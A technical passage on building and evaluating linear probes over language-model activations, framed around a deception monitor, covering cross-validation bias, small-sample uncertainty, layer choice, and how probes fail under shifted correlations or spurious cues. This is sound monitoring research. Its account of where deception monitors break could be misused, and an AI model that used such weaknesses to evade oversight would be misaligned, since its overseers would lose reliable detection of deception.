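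Fitting preprocessing on validation data as well as training data may do little harm when the preprocessing ignores the labels. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained probes to tell human from AI-written German texts. Standardisation and a rotation to principal components were fitted on data that included the validation texts in the folds used to choose the penalty. Refitting both steps in every fold changed the class separation on short chat messages by −0.03 standard deviations on average (range −0.20 to +0.12).

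Pooling leave-one-out scores to compute an AUROC can bias it downward. Holding out a positive example leaves slightly fewer positives in the training set, which lowers the intercept and so the held-out score, while holding out a negative raises it. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) reports an average AUROC of 0.23, instead of 0.5, for penalised logistic regression on random data.

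The shift matters most with a strong ridge, which shrinks the differences between scores but not the shift in the intercept. In the running example with uncorrelated dimensions, the two cancel at about λ = 430τ. Above that, the pooled AUROC is below 0.5 and tends to 0 as λ grows, although the direction has an AUROC of 0.75 on new data. A researcher who chose λ by pooled AUROC would therefore wrongly reject the mean difference. Austin and colleagues report the same bias against strong regularisation.

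Their remedy is to drop a random example of the opposite class from the training set for each held-out example. Across 49 public datasets, this raised the median AUROC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. In four published medical analyses, the gain was only 0.005 to 0.021. Treder's block formula also covers this case and requires inverting a 2 × 2 matrix for each held-out example. For matched pairs of one positive and one negative, leaving out a whole pair already keeps the classes balanced.

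### What a small test set can show

An AUROC from a few test examples is very uncertain. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* gives a simplified form of Hanley and McNeil's standard error for an AUROC of A:

√( A²(1 − A)/[(1 + A)n₁] + A(1 − A)²/[(2 − A)n₀] ),

where n₁ and n₀ now count test examples. For A = 0.90 with 10 positives and 10 negatives, this is 0.071, and the full formula gives 0.074. Two standard errors either side would run from 0.75 to above 1, which is impossible, so a symmetric interval is already a poor description. With 100 of each class the standard error is 0.023, and getting it down to 0.01 takes about 500 of each.

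The formula assumes a particular shape for the ROC curve. On 40 molecular datasets, its results were close to those of a method that uses the actual scores, and the two largest differences were on the datasets with only 8 and 16 positives.

Adding negatives reduces the standard error only modestly. At A = 0.90, the first term is 0.043/n₁ and the second is 0.008/n₀, so the positives contribute most of the uncertainty. With 10 positives, going from 10 to 1,000 negatives lowers the standard error from 0.074 to 0.065.

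Negatives do help in estimating the false-alarm rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms among m independent negatives is (1 − p)^m. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/m, the 95% upper bound on the rate. Even if the probe flagged none of the 100 honest replies in the running example, the upper bound would be about 3%. Showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 negatives without a false alarm, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single false alarm raises the bound to about 4.7/m.

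The same calculation applies when the threshold is the highest score among m held-out negatives. The false-alarm rate on new data then averages 1/(m + 1) and has a 5% chance of exceeding 3/m.

Running the probe on a few thousand ordinary replies is a safer way to set the threshold than fitting a Gaussian to the negative scores and extrapolating to a rate too low to observe. If the scores follow a t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which is nearly Gaussian, a threshold fitted this way for a 0.1% false-alarm rate gives about 0.3%. If some of the ordinary replies are deceptive, and the probe scores deceptive replies higher on average, the share it flags will overstate the false-alarm rate, which is safer than understating it.

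### Tokens from one transcript

In all these formulas, the sample size is the number of independent examples. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns that Hanley and McNeil's formula may understate the uncertainty when several lesions come from one patient. Tokens from one transcript raise the same problem, since they share a topic, a style and usually a label.

Suppose there are T transcripts with M tokens each, every score has variance σ², and any two scores from the same transcript have correlation r. The variance of the average score is then

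σ²[1 + (M − 1)r]/(TM),

because each token also has a covariance of rσ² with the M − 1 others in its transcript. The tokens are therefore worth

TM/[1 + (M − 1)r]

independent ones. With 50 transcripts of 200 tokens and a correlation of 0.5, this is 10,000/100.5, or about 100. The first ten tokens of each transcript would already be worth 91, and no number of tokens could take the total past T/r = 100.

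This formula is exact for an average but only a guide for AUROC or false alarms. Even so, it shows that treating tokens as independent can make the bound on the false-alarm rate far too low. If the probe flags none of 10,000 honest tokens from such transcripts, the rule above seems to bound the rate at 0.03%, but those tokens are equivalent to only 100 independent examples, which support a bound of 3%. If an alarm on any token flags the whole transcript, the sample size is 50 transcripts and the bound is 6%.

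To get a confidence interval for AUROC, one can resample whole transcripts with replacement and recompute AUROC each time. Laubrock did this with groups, each containing a human text and the AI texts derived from it. Resampling groups instead of individual examples makes little difference when the groups are small. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) had 67 positive examples about 63 people and got a 95% interval of 0.866 to 0.939 by resampling people and 0.863 to 0.940 by resampling examples.

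### Keeping related examples together

Dependence between examples also matters when splitting data into training and test sets. If tokens from one transcript appear in both sets, the probe can score well by using features specific to that transcript. Splitting pairs of nearly identical prompts with opposite labels between the sets can instead lower the score.

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects two errors in its first version. The probes had to tell which of two replies a person preferred. One probe used the difference between the two replies' activations. Its accuracy was 84.5% when the test rows came from its training pairs, but 61.5% on new pairs. Another probe labelled single replies and was right only 21.75% of the time, far below chance, because 74% of the test replies had the other reply in their pair in the training set. Both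 replies in a pair share the same conversation up to the last reply, so the probe tended to give a test reply the other reply's label, which was always wrong. Keeping both replies in the same split raised the accuracy to 54.9%.

The first version had interpreted the low score to mean that the model represents preference only as a comparison between replies. Yen found the same fault in a probe for conflicts between a passage and the model's stored facts. At one layer, held-out accuracy was 0.244 when pairs were split across the two sets and 0.56 when they were kept together.

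Grouping does not always change the result. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), keeping all continuations of a question in one fold changed accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on every task. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), grouped and ungrouped AUROCs agreed within 0.003 for five models. But nobody can tell in advance whether grouping will matter, and a grouped split takes no extra compute.

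The right way to group examples depends on what they share. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) keeps the prose and poetry versions of a prompt together, and *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) keeps all recordings of a speaker together.

### Choosing the layer, the token and λ

A probe study may try 32 layers, several token positions and a dozen ridge strengths. If it reports the best score on the test data, that score is partly due to luck. Suppose ten candidates all have a true AUROC of 0.90, with independent errors, and the test set has 50 examples per class. The standard error is 0.032, and the best of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors too high, at about 0.95. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, which reduces this effect, but the study also tries far more than ten combinations, which increases it.

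An ordinary confidence interval for the best layer's score does not account for choosing that layer from many. *PRISM* (2026) warns of this problem in its own intervals, and adds that even narrow ones are weak evidence that the selected layer is reliable.

The simplest solution is to use three separate sets. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) splits one of its datasets by query, with 60% for fitting, 20% for choosing the layer and the ridge strength, and 20% for a single final test. With 200 labels, this split would leave only 40 test examples. Nested cross-validation uses the labels more fully, because one makes the choices in an inner round within each training fold and uses the outer fold only to measure the result. One can also fix some choices beforehand, as Laubrock did by reporting probes at two-thirds of each model's depth.

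*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) does this at about the scale of the running example, with 100 prompts, 42 of them positive, and 8,192 dimensions. The study used an inner round of cross-validation to choose the penalty, then shuffled the labels and repeated the whole procedure 200 times per layer to measure how well it scores when the labels are unrelated to the activations.

Shuffling the labels also gives the right baseline for accuracy, which may not be 50%. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026), there were about four times as many negatives as positives, and the classifier averaged 57 to 61% on shuffled labels. The shuffle should preserve the group structure, which for matched pairs means swapping the labels within randomly chosen pairs.

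With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. A Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, so 200 shuffles are enough for at most ten layers. It is better to record the highest AUROC across all layers in each shuffle and compare the real maximum with those values, because this accounts directly for the choice of layer. Reusing H makes it practical to run thousands of shuffles.

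Yen's study shows why passing this test is not enough. The probe was trained on one kind of conflict and tested on another, in which a model asked to split a biography into separate claims replaced an altered year with the true one. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 at the last layer, and none of 2,000 shuffles matched the AUROC at its best layer. But the middle 95% of random directions at the last layer had AUROCs from 0.09 to 0.91, because the two groups of claims differed so much that many arbitrary directions separated them. After correction for 21 layers, the probe beat random directions only at the last layer, and only under two of the three ways of drawing them.

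## Measured comparisons with other linear probes

Marks and Tegmark used Fisher's rule, the corrected form of their mass-mean probe, on test statements from the same dataset as the training examples. They used the mean difference alone on every other dataset.

Their reason was a weakness they saw in logistic regression. Suppose truth corresponds to one direction in the activations, and an unrelated feature such as topic corresponds to another that isn't at right angles to it. True and false statements both vary in topic, so the direction that best separates them tilts away from the topic direction. Logistic regression finds this tilted direction, which is best for classifying similar statements but isn't the direction of truth. If both classes cover the same mix of topics, the mean difference recovers the direction of truth. Multiplying it by the inverse covariance adds the tilt, which helps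 as long as new statements vary in the same way as the training statements.

"The Geometry of Truth" compares mass-mean probes with logistic regression and contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised method that looks for a direction separating statements from their opposites. It tests them in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, fitting each probe to 80% of a dataset of simple statements, such as claims about which country a city is in. On average over the test datasets, mass-mean probes were less accurate than both other methods in the smallest model and about as accurate in the two larger ones.

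Those averages mostly measure the plain mean difference, because Fisher's rule applied only to the held-out 20% of the training dataset. It also had little room to show an advantage there, since Marks and Tegmark reported over 97% accuracy on each of their datasets for probes fitted to it, according to *How well do truth probes generalise?*, an online replication. Some of their covariance estimates were also singular, because the two datasets of number comparisons together gave 3,168 training statements, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of even the smallest model.

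The replication covers many more datasets, 18 in all, including film reviews, news topics and science exams. It fits eight kinds of probe to Llama-2-13B-chat, each on 400 questions from one dataset, and tests them on up to 2,000 other questions. Fisher's rule did better than the mean difference on new questions from the same dataset, but was the worst of the eight probes on other datasets. In a comment on the replication, Marks reported the same pattern.

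This test probably used a weak version of the Fisher probe. Even with five answers per question, 400 questions give only 2,000 activations in 5,120 dimensions. The replication used scikit-learn's implementation, which applies no shrinkage by default. If it kept the defaults, a version with shrinkage might well have gained more within each dataset.

### Two to ten examples per class

*Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling*, which contains the degeneracy proof described earlier, also has the most direct measurements of Fisher's method with few labels. It uses four datasets of short texts: Banking77 (77 kinds of customer request), CLINC150 (150 kinds of request to an assistant), TREC (six types of question) and AG News (four news topics). For each dataset, the study draws 2, 3, 5 or 10 examples per class, ten times, and measures accuracy on the full official test set.

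Three embedding models turn the texts into vectors. MiniLM (384 dimensions) and BGE-large (1,024) are bidirectional, so each token's vector can depend on the text on both sides of it. E5-Mistral (4,096) started as a decoder, the kind of transformer that generates text, and was then retrained to produce embeddings. Four datasets, three models and four sample sizes make 48 settings, 16 for each model.

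The Fisher classifier uses a covariance Ŝ pooled over all classes, with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. It gives class c the score

m_c'Ŝ⁻¹x − ½ m_c'Ŝ⁻¹m_c

and picks the class with the highest score. One rival is logistic regression, with a penalty chosen by cross-validation within the same few examples. The other is nearest centroid, which picks the class whose mean is closest. With two classes, nearest centroid is the mean-difference probe with its threshold at the midpoint.

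On E5-Mistral, the Fisher classifier beat both other probes in all 16 settings, logistic regression by an average of 3.1 percentage points and nearest centroid by 7.1. On BGE-large, it lost to nearest centroid in all 16 settings. The table gives accuracies for Banking77 with five examples per class.

| Classifier | MiniLM | BGE-large | E5-Mistral | E5-Mistral, reduced to 1,024 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
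| Logistic regression, tuned | 79.7% | 85.4% | 72.0% | 71.9% |
| Nearest centroid | 76.8% | 84.6% | 60.2% | 63.3% |
| Fisher with shrinkage | 77.1% | 82.1% | 76.0% | 75.4% |

The last column shows a test of whether E5-Mistral differs from the others only because it has more dimensions. Projecting its embeddings onto their 1,024 leading principal components gives them as many dimensions as BGE-large's, but the Fisher classifier keeps nearly all of its lead. The projection keeps the directions of greatest variance, so it removes dimensions without making the variance much more even. The result therefore fits the explanation that the shape of the covariance matters more than the number of dimensions.

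The study found the pattern on E5-Mistral only after the main comparison, using a related classifier with a cross-validated ridge, so it fixed its criteria before testing the pattern again. In the new test, the Fisher classifier's gain over nearest centroid was larger on E5-Mistral than on BGE-large in all 16 pairs of dataset and sample size, by an average of 8.6 points. After the projection, the gain was still larger on E5-Mistral in all eight pairs tested. But these results come from four datasets and a single decoder-based model, so they are much weaker evidence than 16 independent results would be.

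The Fisher classifier's advantage over logistic regression shrinks quickly as labels are added. On Banking77, the study's figures imply that its lead on E5-Mistral and its lead on BGE-large differ by 10.0 points with two examples per class, 7.3 with five, 4.0 with ten and 1.5 with thirty. On BGE-large, it trails logistic regression with five examples per class.

The advantage over nearest centroid lasts longer. For the classifier with the cross-validated ridge, the same kind of difference is 14.7 points with ten examples per class and 11.4 with thirty. This makes sense because with more labels, logistic regression can learn which directions are noisy, while nearest centroid never uses the covariance.

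These experiments test topic and intent classification on sentence embeddings, not detection of a behaviour. Sentence-embedding models are trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, which favours nearest centroid. An honest and a deceptive reply can have nearly the same topic and wording. Language models also aren't trained to group texts this way, so the covariance of their residual stream activations may be less favourable to nearest centroid.

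For ordinary text classification, changing the embedding model would often help more than changing the classifier. Even with the Fisher classifier, E5-Mistral matched the better of BGE-large's two baselines in only 4 of 16 settings, all on TREC. But someone monitoring a particular language model can't switch models, so a gain of a few points from the classifier matters more.

### Tuned logistic probes and mean differences

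In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison on residual-stream activations. It has no Fisher probe, but it shows how strong a logistic probe becomes when its penalty is tuned. They used six two-class datasets and six instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. For every layer, they fitted probes to the last token's activation over five random splits, with about 64% of the examples for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing.

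Their tuned probe is logistic regression with an L2 penalty. They rescaled each dimension to unit variance, chose the penalty with the highest validation accuracy, and refitted the probe on the combined training and validation examples. One comparison probe used a fixed penalty. Another was the plain mean difference on the original activations, with its threshold at the midpoint.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the six models, at the layer with the best validation accuracy.

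| Dataset | Mean difference | Logistic, fixed penalty | Logistic, tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities (location claims) | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| STSA (sentiment) | 91.0% | 92.9% | 94.2% |
| Sarcasm | 86.7% | 91.7% | 92.7% |
| CounterFact (factual claims) | 79.8% | 80.0% | 84.3% |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 70.0% | 70.2% | 76.1% |
| Common (assorted claims) | 69.9% | 67.1% | 73.4% |
| Average | 82.7% | 83.6% | 86.6% |

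Tuning the penalty mattered more than choosing logistic regression over the mean difference. With a fixed penalty, logistic regression scored only 0.9 points higher than the mean difference on average, and it did worse in 14 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset. Tuning added another 3.1 points. The tuned probe did worse than the mean difference in only two combinations, both on Cities and by at most 0.2 points.

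The fixed penalty is a common choice, equivalent to scikit-learn's default of C = 1. The few-shot study originally used C = 1 and found that it lowered the logistic probe's accuracy by 3 to 4 points in every setting. This is about the size of the Fisher classifier's average lead on E5-Mistral, so the lead would have looked about twice as large without tuning.

The effect of a fixed C, like that of a fixed ridge strength, depends on the units of the activations. Rescaling each dimension to unit variance makes C more comparable between models, but the best value still depends on the number of examples and dimensions.

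Gao and colleagues' comparison also gives the tuned probe an advantage over the mean difference that has nothing to do with logistic regression. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the dimensions' variances. After rescaling, the mean difference is D^(−1/2)δ̂, and a logistic probe with a very strong penalty points in that direction. Converting the weights back to the original units multiplies them by D^(−1/2) again, which gives

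D⁻¹δ̂.

This is essentially the diagonal rule. The tuned probe could therefore correct for outlier dimensions at its strongest penalty, while the mean-difference probe used activations that had not been rescaled. Testing a mean-difference probe on rescaled activations would show how much of the 4-point gap comes from the rescaling.

The threshold may also explain part of the gap, because Gao and colleagues report accuracy instead of AUROC, and the midpoint threshold used with the mean difference can be biased.

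The two more elaborate methods did no better than the tuned logistic probe, which averaged 86.6%. One, GCS, represents a concept by a distribution over many directions and averaged 84.9% at the best layer. The other, xRFM, is nonlinear and averaged 86.4%. A Fisher probe would therefore have to beat a tuned logistic probe to count as an improvement on data like these.

Gao and colleagues also tested how much each direction changes when some of the training data is missing. They dropped a random 20% of the examples, refitted the probe, repeated this 20 times and averaged the absolute cosine similarity between pairs of the resulting directions. Over 18 combinations of model and dataset, the median of this average was 0.90 for the tuned probe and 0.81 for the probe with the fixed penalty. The mean difference was more stable than either.

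These similarities are easy to overrate, because two runs that each keep 80% of the examples share most of their data. Suppose the labels are random, so that the true mean difference is zero. Let D̂ be the mean difference computed from all the examples. Each run's direction is D̂ plus an error from the missing fifth, whose expected squared length is 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25 times that of D̂. In high dimensions, with errors that are nearly at right angles to each other, the cosine similarity between two runs is then about

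1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

A mean difference fitted to meaningless labels would therefore score about 0.8 on this test. A weakly penalised logistic probe should behave similarly when dimensions far outnumber examples. Fitting the two directions to separate halves of the data would be a better test, since any agreement would then have to come from the classes.

Another of their experiments helps show how well results carry over to other sample sizes. For 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, they reduced the number of training examples in steps and compared the tuned probe's accuracy with a prediction based on theory for Gaussian data. With the best ridge strength in the grid for each combination, the median correlation between the two was 0.90. They interpret this as evidence that accuracy depends on the ratio of examples to dimensions. However, the number of dimensions was fixed within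 each combination, so the number of examples alone could explain the trend equally well.

### From 32 labels to a million

Wu and Wei measured how probes improve with more labels, on data hard enough that the probes keep improving. They built six datasets on truth, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. Each has up to a million labelled examples, in pairs that share every word except those that decide the label. They fitted probes to 20 base models from five families, using ten sample sizes from 32 to a million labels, and tested each probe on 36,000 examples.

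The comparison covers two kinds of probe. The last-token probe is logistic regression on one layer's activation at the final token, with the layer and regularization penalty both tuned. The streaming probe computes a linear score at every token from all layers together, smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens and takes the maximum. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and the streaming probe has 100,352.

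Their fitted curve for the streaming probe describes its error, E = 1 − AUROC, as

E = F + (0.5 − F) × D₀/(D + D₀).

Here D is the number of labels and F is the lowest error the model allows with any number of labels. With no labels, the error is 0.5 (chance). With D₀ labels, it is halfway between chance and F.

On the truth dataset, probes on larger models needed far fewer labels. For the Qwen2.5 family, D₀ fell from 8,177 labels at 0.5 billion parameters to 243 at 72 billion. The last-token probe needed fewer still, and its D₀ fell from 1,788 to 15. Its error declines more gradually with additional labels, so the formula for its curve uses D^0.61 and D₀^0.61 in place of D and D₀.

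For the 7-billion-parameter model, these curves have a D₀ of 99 for the last-token probe and 2,132 for the streaming probe. With the running example's 200 labels, the last-token probe's error has fallen about 61% of the way from chance to its lowest value, and the streaming probe's about 9%. These correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.73 and 0.53. The curves differ from the measured errors by about 0.03 on average, so these values are approximate, but the difference between the probes is much larger.

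With 32 labels on the largest Qwen2.5 model, the last-token probe outperformed the streaming probe by 0.28 AUROC. The streaming probe needed about 10,000 labels to catch up on the three largest models and 32,000 on the four smaller ones. With a million labels, it led by 0.08 on the smallest model but by less than 0.005 on the two largest. The extra capacity that helped Hollinsworth and colleagues detect sabotage with 153,000 training rows could therefore hurt performance with 200.

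Tasks differ greatly, so performance with 32 labels is not always near chance. The table gives the number of labels the streaming probe needs to reach a given AUROC in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters.

| Task | AUROC 0.80, 7B | AUROC 0.80, 72B | AUROC 0.90, 7B | AUROC 0.90, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 96 | 32 or fewer | 920 | 120 |
| Prompt injections | 250 | 34 | 8,200 | 1,300 |
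| Sycophancy | 870 | 280 | 3,000 | 780 |
| Policy violations | 2,600 | 1,100 | 220,000 | 88,000 |
| Jailbreaks | 5,000 | 540 | more than a million | 20,000 |
| Truth | 6,200 | 480 | more than a million | 2,900 |

Wu and Wei also tried more flexible versions of the last-token probe on the truth dataset. With a million labels, replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network on the same layer lowered AUROC by an average of 0.001 over 13 models. Learning weights for the last 64 tokens was more useful, lowering the error by 0.025 to 0.046 with 10,000 labels. But with only 100 labels, from which the 64 token weights also had to be estimated, the last token alone was better by 0.028 to 0.065.

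The experiments include no Fisher or mean-difference probe, so they don't show whether Fisher's method would need fewer labels than logistic regression. Efron's calculation doesn't apply here, because it assumes many more examples than dimensions. Training a shrunk Fisher probe on the same last-token activations with 32, 100 and 316 labels would settle the question, since logistic regression is far from its lowest error at those sizes.

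### Why the results differ

The shape of the covariance explains most of the disagreement between these studies. On BGE-large, the noise seems to be about equally strong in all directions, which leaves little for a covariance estimate to correct. On E5-Mistral, nearest centroid performs much worse than methods that can correct for the noise.

*Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* offers some independent evidence for this. Besides fitting classifiers, it measured how well separated the classes are after dividing each direction by its total variance. E5-Mistral ranked first of the three models on this measure, both with the full training sets and with samples as small as those in the few-shot tests. So E5-Mistral did encode the class information, mostly in directions that nearest centroid underweights.

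Results on residual-stream activations look more like those on E5-Mistral than those on BGE-large. The mean difference did much worse than the best ridge in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, and worse than logistic probes in experiments by Cho and colleagues. Gao and colleagues averaged over all layers instead of taking the best one, and their tuned logistic probe beat the mean difference by 7.2 points. The exception is Mohammad and Bayazıt's many-layer detector for harmful prompts, where the mean difference did almost as well as the best covariance estimate.

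A few examples can be enough to correct for the noise. With two examples per class on AG News, the covariance is estimated from eight texts, with only four degrees of freedom in up to 4,096 dimensions. The Fisher classifier still beat nearest centroid on E5-Mistral, probably because much of the variation within classes lies along a few directions, which can be partly estimated from even four differences between texts. In the other directions, shrinkage leaves the difference between class means almost unchanged.

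At ten examples per class, having more classes improves the estimate of the pooled covariance. With n examples and L classes, the estimate has n − L degrees of freedom, which gives 693 on Banking77, 36 on AG News and 18 for a probe with two classes. A two-class deception probe would need 695 labels in total to estimate its covariance as well as the Banking77 classifier does. The few-shot results for AG News and TREC come from far smaller samples than the running example's 200 labels.

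More classes don't always favour the Fisher classifier, though. On the two bidirectional models, it beat or matched logistic regression in all eight TREC settings but in none of the eight on CLINC150, which has 25 times as many classes. Comparing only these two probes would wrongly credit the covariance for the TREC result, which came mostly from logistic regression doing badly. The Fisher classifier beat or matched nearest centroid, which ignores the covariance, in only one of the eight TREC settings. In that setting, MiniLM with five examples per class, accuracy was 52.9% for the Fisher classifier, 52.6% for nearest centroid and 47.2% for logistic regression.

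Some datasets are too easy to show differences between probes. Gao and colleagues' three probes averaged within 0.6 points of one another on Cities but were up to 6.1 points apart on HateXplain. Wu and Wei's streaming probe reached an AUROC of 0.90 with 32 labels on 7 of 14 public safety datasets. A classifier that counts words and ignores their order had AUROCs between 0.70 and 1.00 across the 14 datasets. A probe can do well on such data by detecting vocabulary, so a tie between two probes is weak evidence of how they would compare on subtler behaviour.

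Mohammad and Bayazıt's test on harmful requests with 100 training examples is the closest to the running example, but it gives no result for the mean difference at that size. The case for trying a Fisher probe on deception with 200 labels is therefore indirect. It rests on the clear gains on E5-Mistral at very small sample sizes and on the large gap between the mean difference and better directions in the residual stream.

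### A fair comparison

All probes should use the same activations, including the same layer, token and any rescaling of the dimensions, as Gao and colleagues' results illustrate. If researchers choose the layer separately for each method, they must choose from the same set of layers every time. Otherwise, a method tested with more combinations is more likely to score well by chance.

Researchers should also tune each probe equally thoroughly. For a Fisher probe, they should try ridge strengths in units of τ, from well below τ to a value large enough to give the mean difference. For a logistic probe, they should try an equally wide range of penalties. Neither probe's best value should lie at the edge of its range. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage needs no tuning, so it is also worth comparing with a logistic probe at one fixed penalty, if that penalty was chosen on other datasets.

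The label budget has to include the labels used for tuning. With 200 labels, Gao and colleagues' proportions would leave 128 for training, 32 for validation and 40 for testing. If a probe is 90% accurate, its accuracy on 32 validation examples has a standard error of 5.3 points, which is larger than the gain they found from tuning. Cross-validation uses the labels better, but it can also fail with very small samples. With two examples per class, each inner training fold in the few-shot study had only one example of each class. This left no within-class variation, so every ridge strength gave the same result and the classifier with the cross-validated ridge defaulted to the middle of its grid.

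Compared probes should also turn scores into decisions in the same way. That classifier projects the texts onto at most 30 discriminant directions, then gives each text the label of its nearest training example. With the same covariance correction, removing the limit of 30 raised the number of settings in which it matched or beat logistic regression from 21 to 26 of 48. For two classes, comparing AUROCs avoids most of this problem. When comparing accuracies or false alarms, every probe's threshold has to be set in the same way.

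A comparison at one sample size is also incomplete, because the ranking can change with more labels, as it did for Wu and Wei's two probes. For a probe meant for 200 labels, testing at 50, 100, 200 and 400 would show whether the ranking is stable around that size. Repeating each test with many random draws of labeled examples is equally important, because one unusual example can noticeably shift a class mean when each class has only 25 examples.

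The probes should share these draws and the test set, so that the comparison is paired. Suppose two probes have AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.92 on 100 test examples of each class, with a standard error of about 0.023 each. If their errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 0.033. Because the probes share test examples, their errors might have a correlation of 0.8, which would reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.015. The difference of 0.02 would still be 1.4 standard errors. With 400 test examples of each class, it would be 2.7 standard errors, enough to tell the two probes apart.

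## Use on new data and for steering

The covariance correction can hurt both on new kinds of text and in steering, where a researcher adds the probe's direction to the activations to change what the model does. Most results so far come from test examples that resemble the training examples, but a deployed monitor often has to score other kinds of text.

### When the correlations change

Suppose the new data has mean difference δ* and within-class covariance Σ*. A probe w then separates the classes by

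w'δ* / √(w'Σ*w)

standard deviations. The Fisher direction of the training data maximises this only if Σ*⁻¹δ* points the same way as Σ⁻¹δ.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, δ was (1, 0), the correlation was 0.8, and the Fisher weights (1, −0.8) used the second coordinate to cancel noise in the first. If the correlation is r on new data, the variance of the Fisher score is 1.64 − 1.6r. The table shows the separation at several values of r for the Fisher probe and for a ridge probe with λ = 1, which has weights (1, −0.4).

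| Correlation on new data | Mean difference | Fisher | Ridge, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (as in training) | 1.00 | 1.67 | 1.39 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| −0.8 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

When the correlation reverses, the subtraction adds noise instead of removing it, and the Fisher probe's AUROC falls from 0.88 to 0.66. The mean-difference probe does not use the second coordinate, so its AUROC stays at 0.76.

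With weights (1, −a), the correction helps as long as the correlation in the new data is above a/2. For the Fisher probe, this means the new correlation must be more than half the training correlation, and for the ridge probe, more than a quarter. A larger ridge therefore helps protect against changes in correlation. Cross-validation on the training data can't measure this benefit, because every fold has the same correlations, so it will tend to choose a λ that is too small for data with different correlations.

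If the mean difference stays the same, a researcher can update the correction without new labels by estimating the covariance from the new text. With a correlation of −0.8, this gives weights of (1, 0.8) and restores the separation of 1.67. The earlier cautions about borrowed covariances still apply.

The class means can also change on new data. Suppose the correlation stays at 0.8, but the second coordinate is now on average 1 higher for positives. The Fisher probe subtracts most of the signal, and its separation drops to 0.33, while the mean difference probe's separation stays at 1. If the second coordinate is instead 1 lower for positives, the Fisher probe's separation rises to 3.

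### Spurious cues

Marks and Tegmark's argument for the mean difference concerns a feature, such as topic, that varies independently of the label. It doesn't extend to spurious correlations, where a feature happens to go with the label in the training data, because such a feature shifts the class means and so becomes part of δ.

Whether Fisher's method or the mean-difference probe relies more on a spurious cue depends on how much the cue varies within each class. Suppose there are two uncorrelated coordinates. The first carries the real signal, with a mean difference of 1 and a within-class standard deviation of 1. The second is a spurious cue that also has a mean difference of 1 in training. The mean-difference probe weights both equally. Fisher's method divides the cue's weight by its within-class variance, so it relies on the cue more than the mean-difference probe does if that variance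 is below 1, and less if it is above 1.

| Cue's standard deviation | Probe | Training data | Cue unrelated to label | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Mean difference | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 3 | Fisher | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 1/3 | Mean difference | 1.90 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1/3 | Fisher | 3.16 | 0.32 | −2.53 |

The Fisher probe is far safer when a cue varies a lot within each class, as reply length probably does. When a cue hardly varies within each class, such as the word "deceptive" appearing in every positive example's instructions, the probe depends almost entirely on it and does much worse than chance on data where the cue goes with the opposite class.

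Changing the training data is a more dependable way to improve accuracy on new data than changing the probe. Marks and Tegmark suspected that a feature like "these two words often occur together" correlates with truth in statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", but with falsehood in negated statements. Adding negated statements to the training set improved accuracy on other datasets, mainly on other negated statements.

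Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely continuations of ordinary text were also accurate at separating true from false statements on plain Spanish translations, where a statement's probability and its truth had a correlation of 0.95. On datasets where probable statements tended to be false, the probes did worse than chance.

### Mean-difference and logistic probes on other data

There is little direct evidence on how Fisher probes transfer. In the online replication described earlier, Fisher's rule performed worst of eight probes on other datasets, but the replication probably used no shrinkage. Logistic probes offer an indirect test, since they also correct for within-class noise.

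Bajwa and Poesio compared logistic and mean-difference probes for three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, using either the last token's activation or scores averaged over tokens. They trained the deception probes on examples that differed only in whether an instruction called for honesty or deception, then tested them on two new datasets. On the dataset with the same structure, the best probe was a mean-difference probe, with an AUROC of 0.992. In the other dataset, the model played a character with a reason to lie, and the replies also differed. The best probe on that dataset was logistic, with an AUROC of 0.706.

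The probes for high-stakes situations were trained on synthetic prompts and tested on real conversations, where the AUROC of every probe fell by 0.20 to 0.28. With scores averaged over tokens, the logistic probe reached an AUROC of 0.774 and the mean difference probe reached 0.737. For sycophancy, the best probe on new data was a mean difference probe at the last token, with an AUROC of 0.879.

These results don't consistently favour either method, and other choices mattered more. For example, on the two deception datasets combined, the logistic probe had an AUROC of 0.722 with averaged scores and 0.571 with the last token.

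### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

If two probes point in similar directions, one might expect them to work on the same data. But ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide to this. Ying and colleagues instead fit a reference probe v to labelled examples of the new data, and compare it with a candidate probe u by

u'Mv / √(u'Mu × v'Mv),

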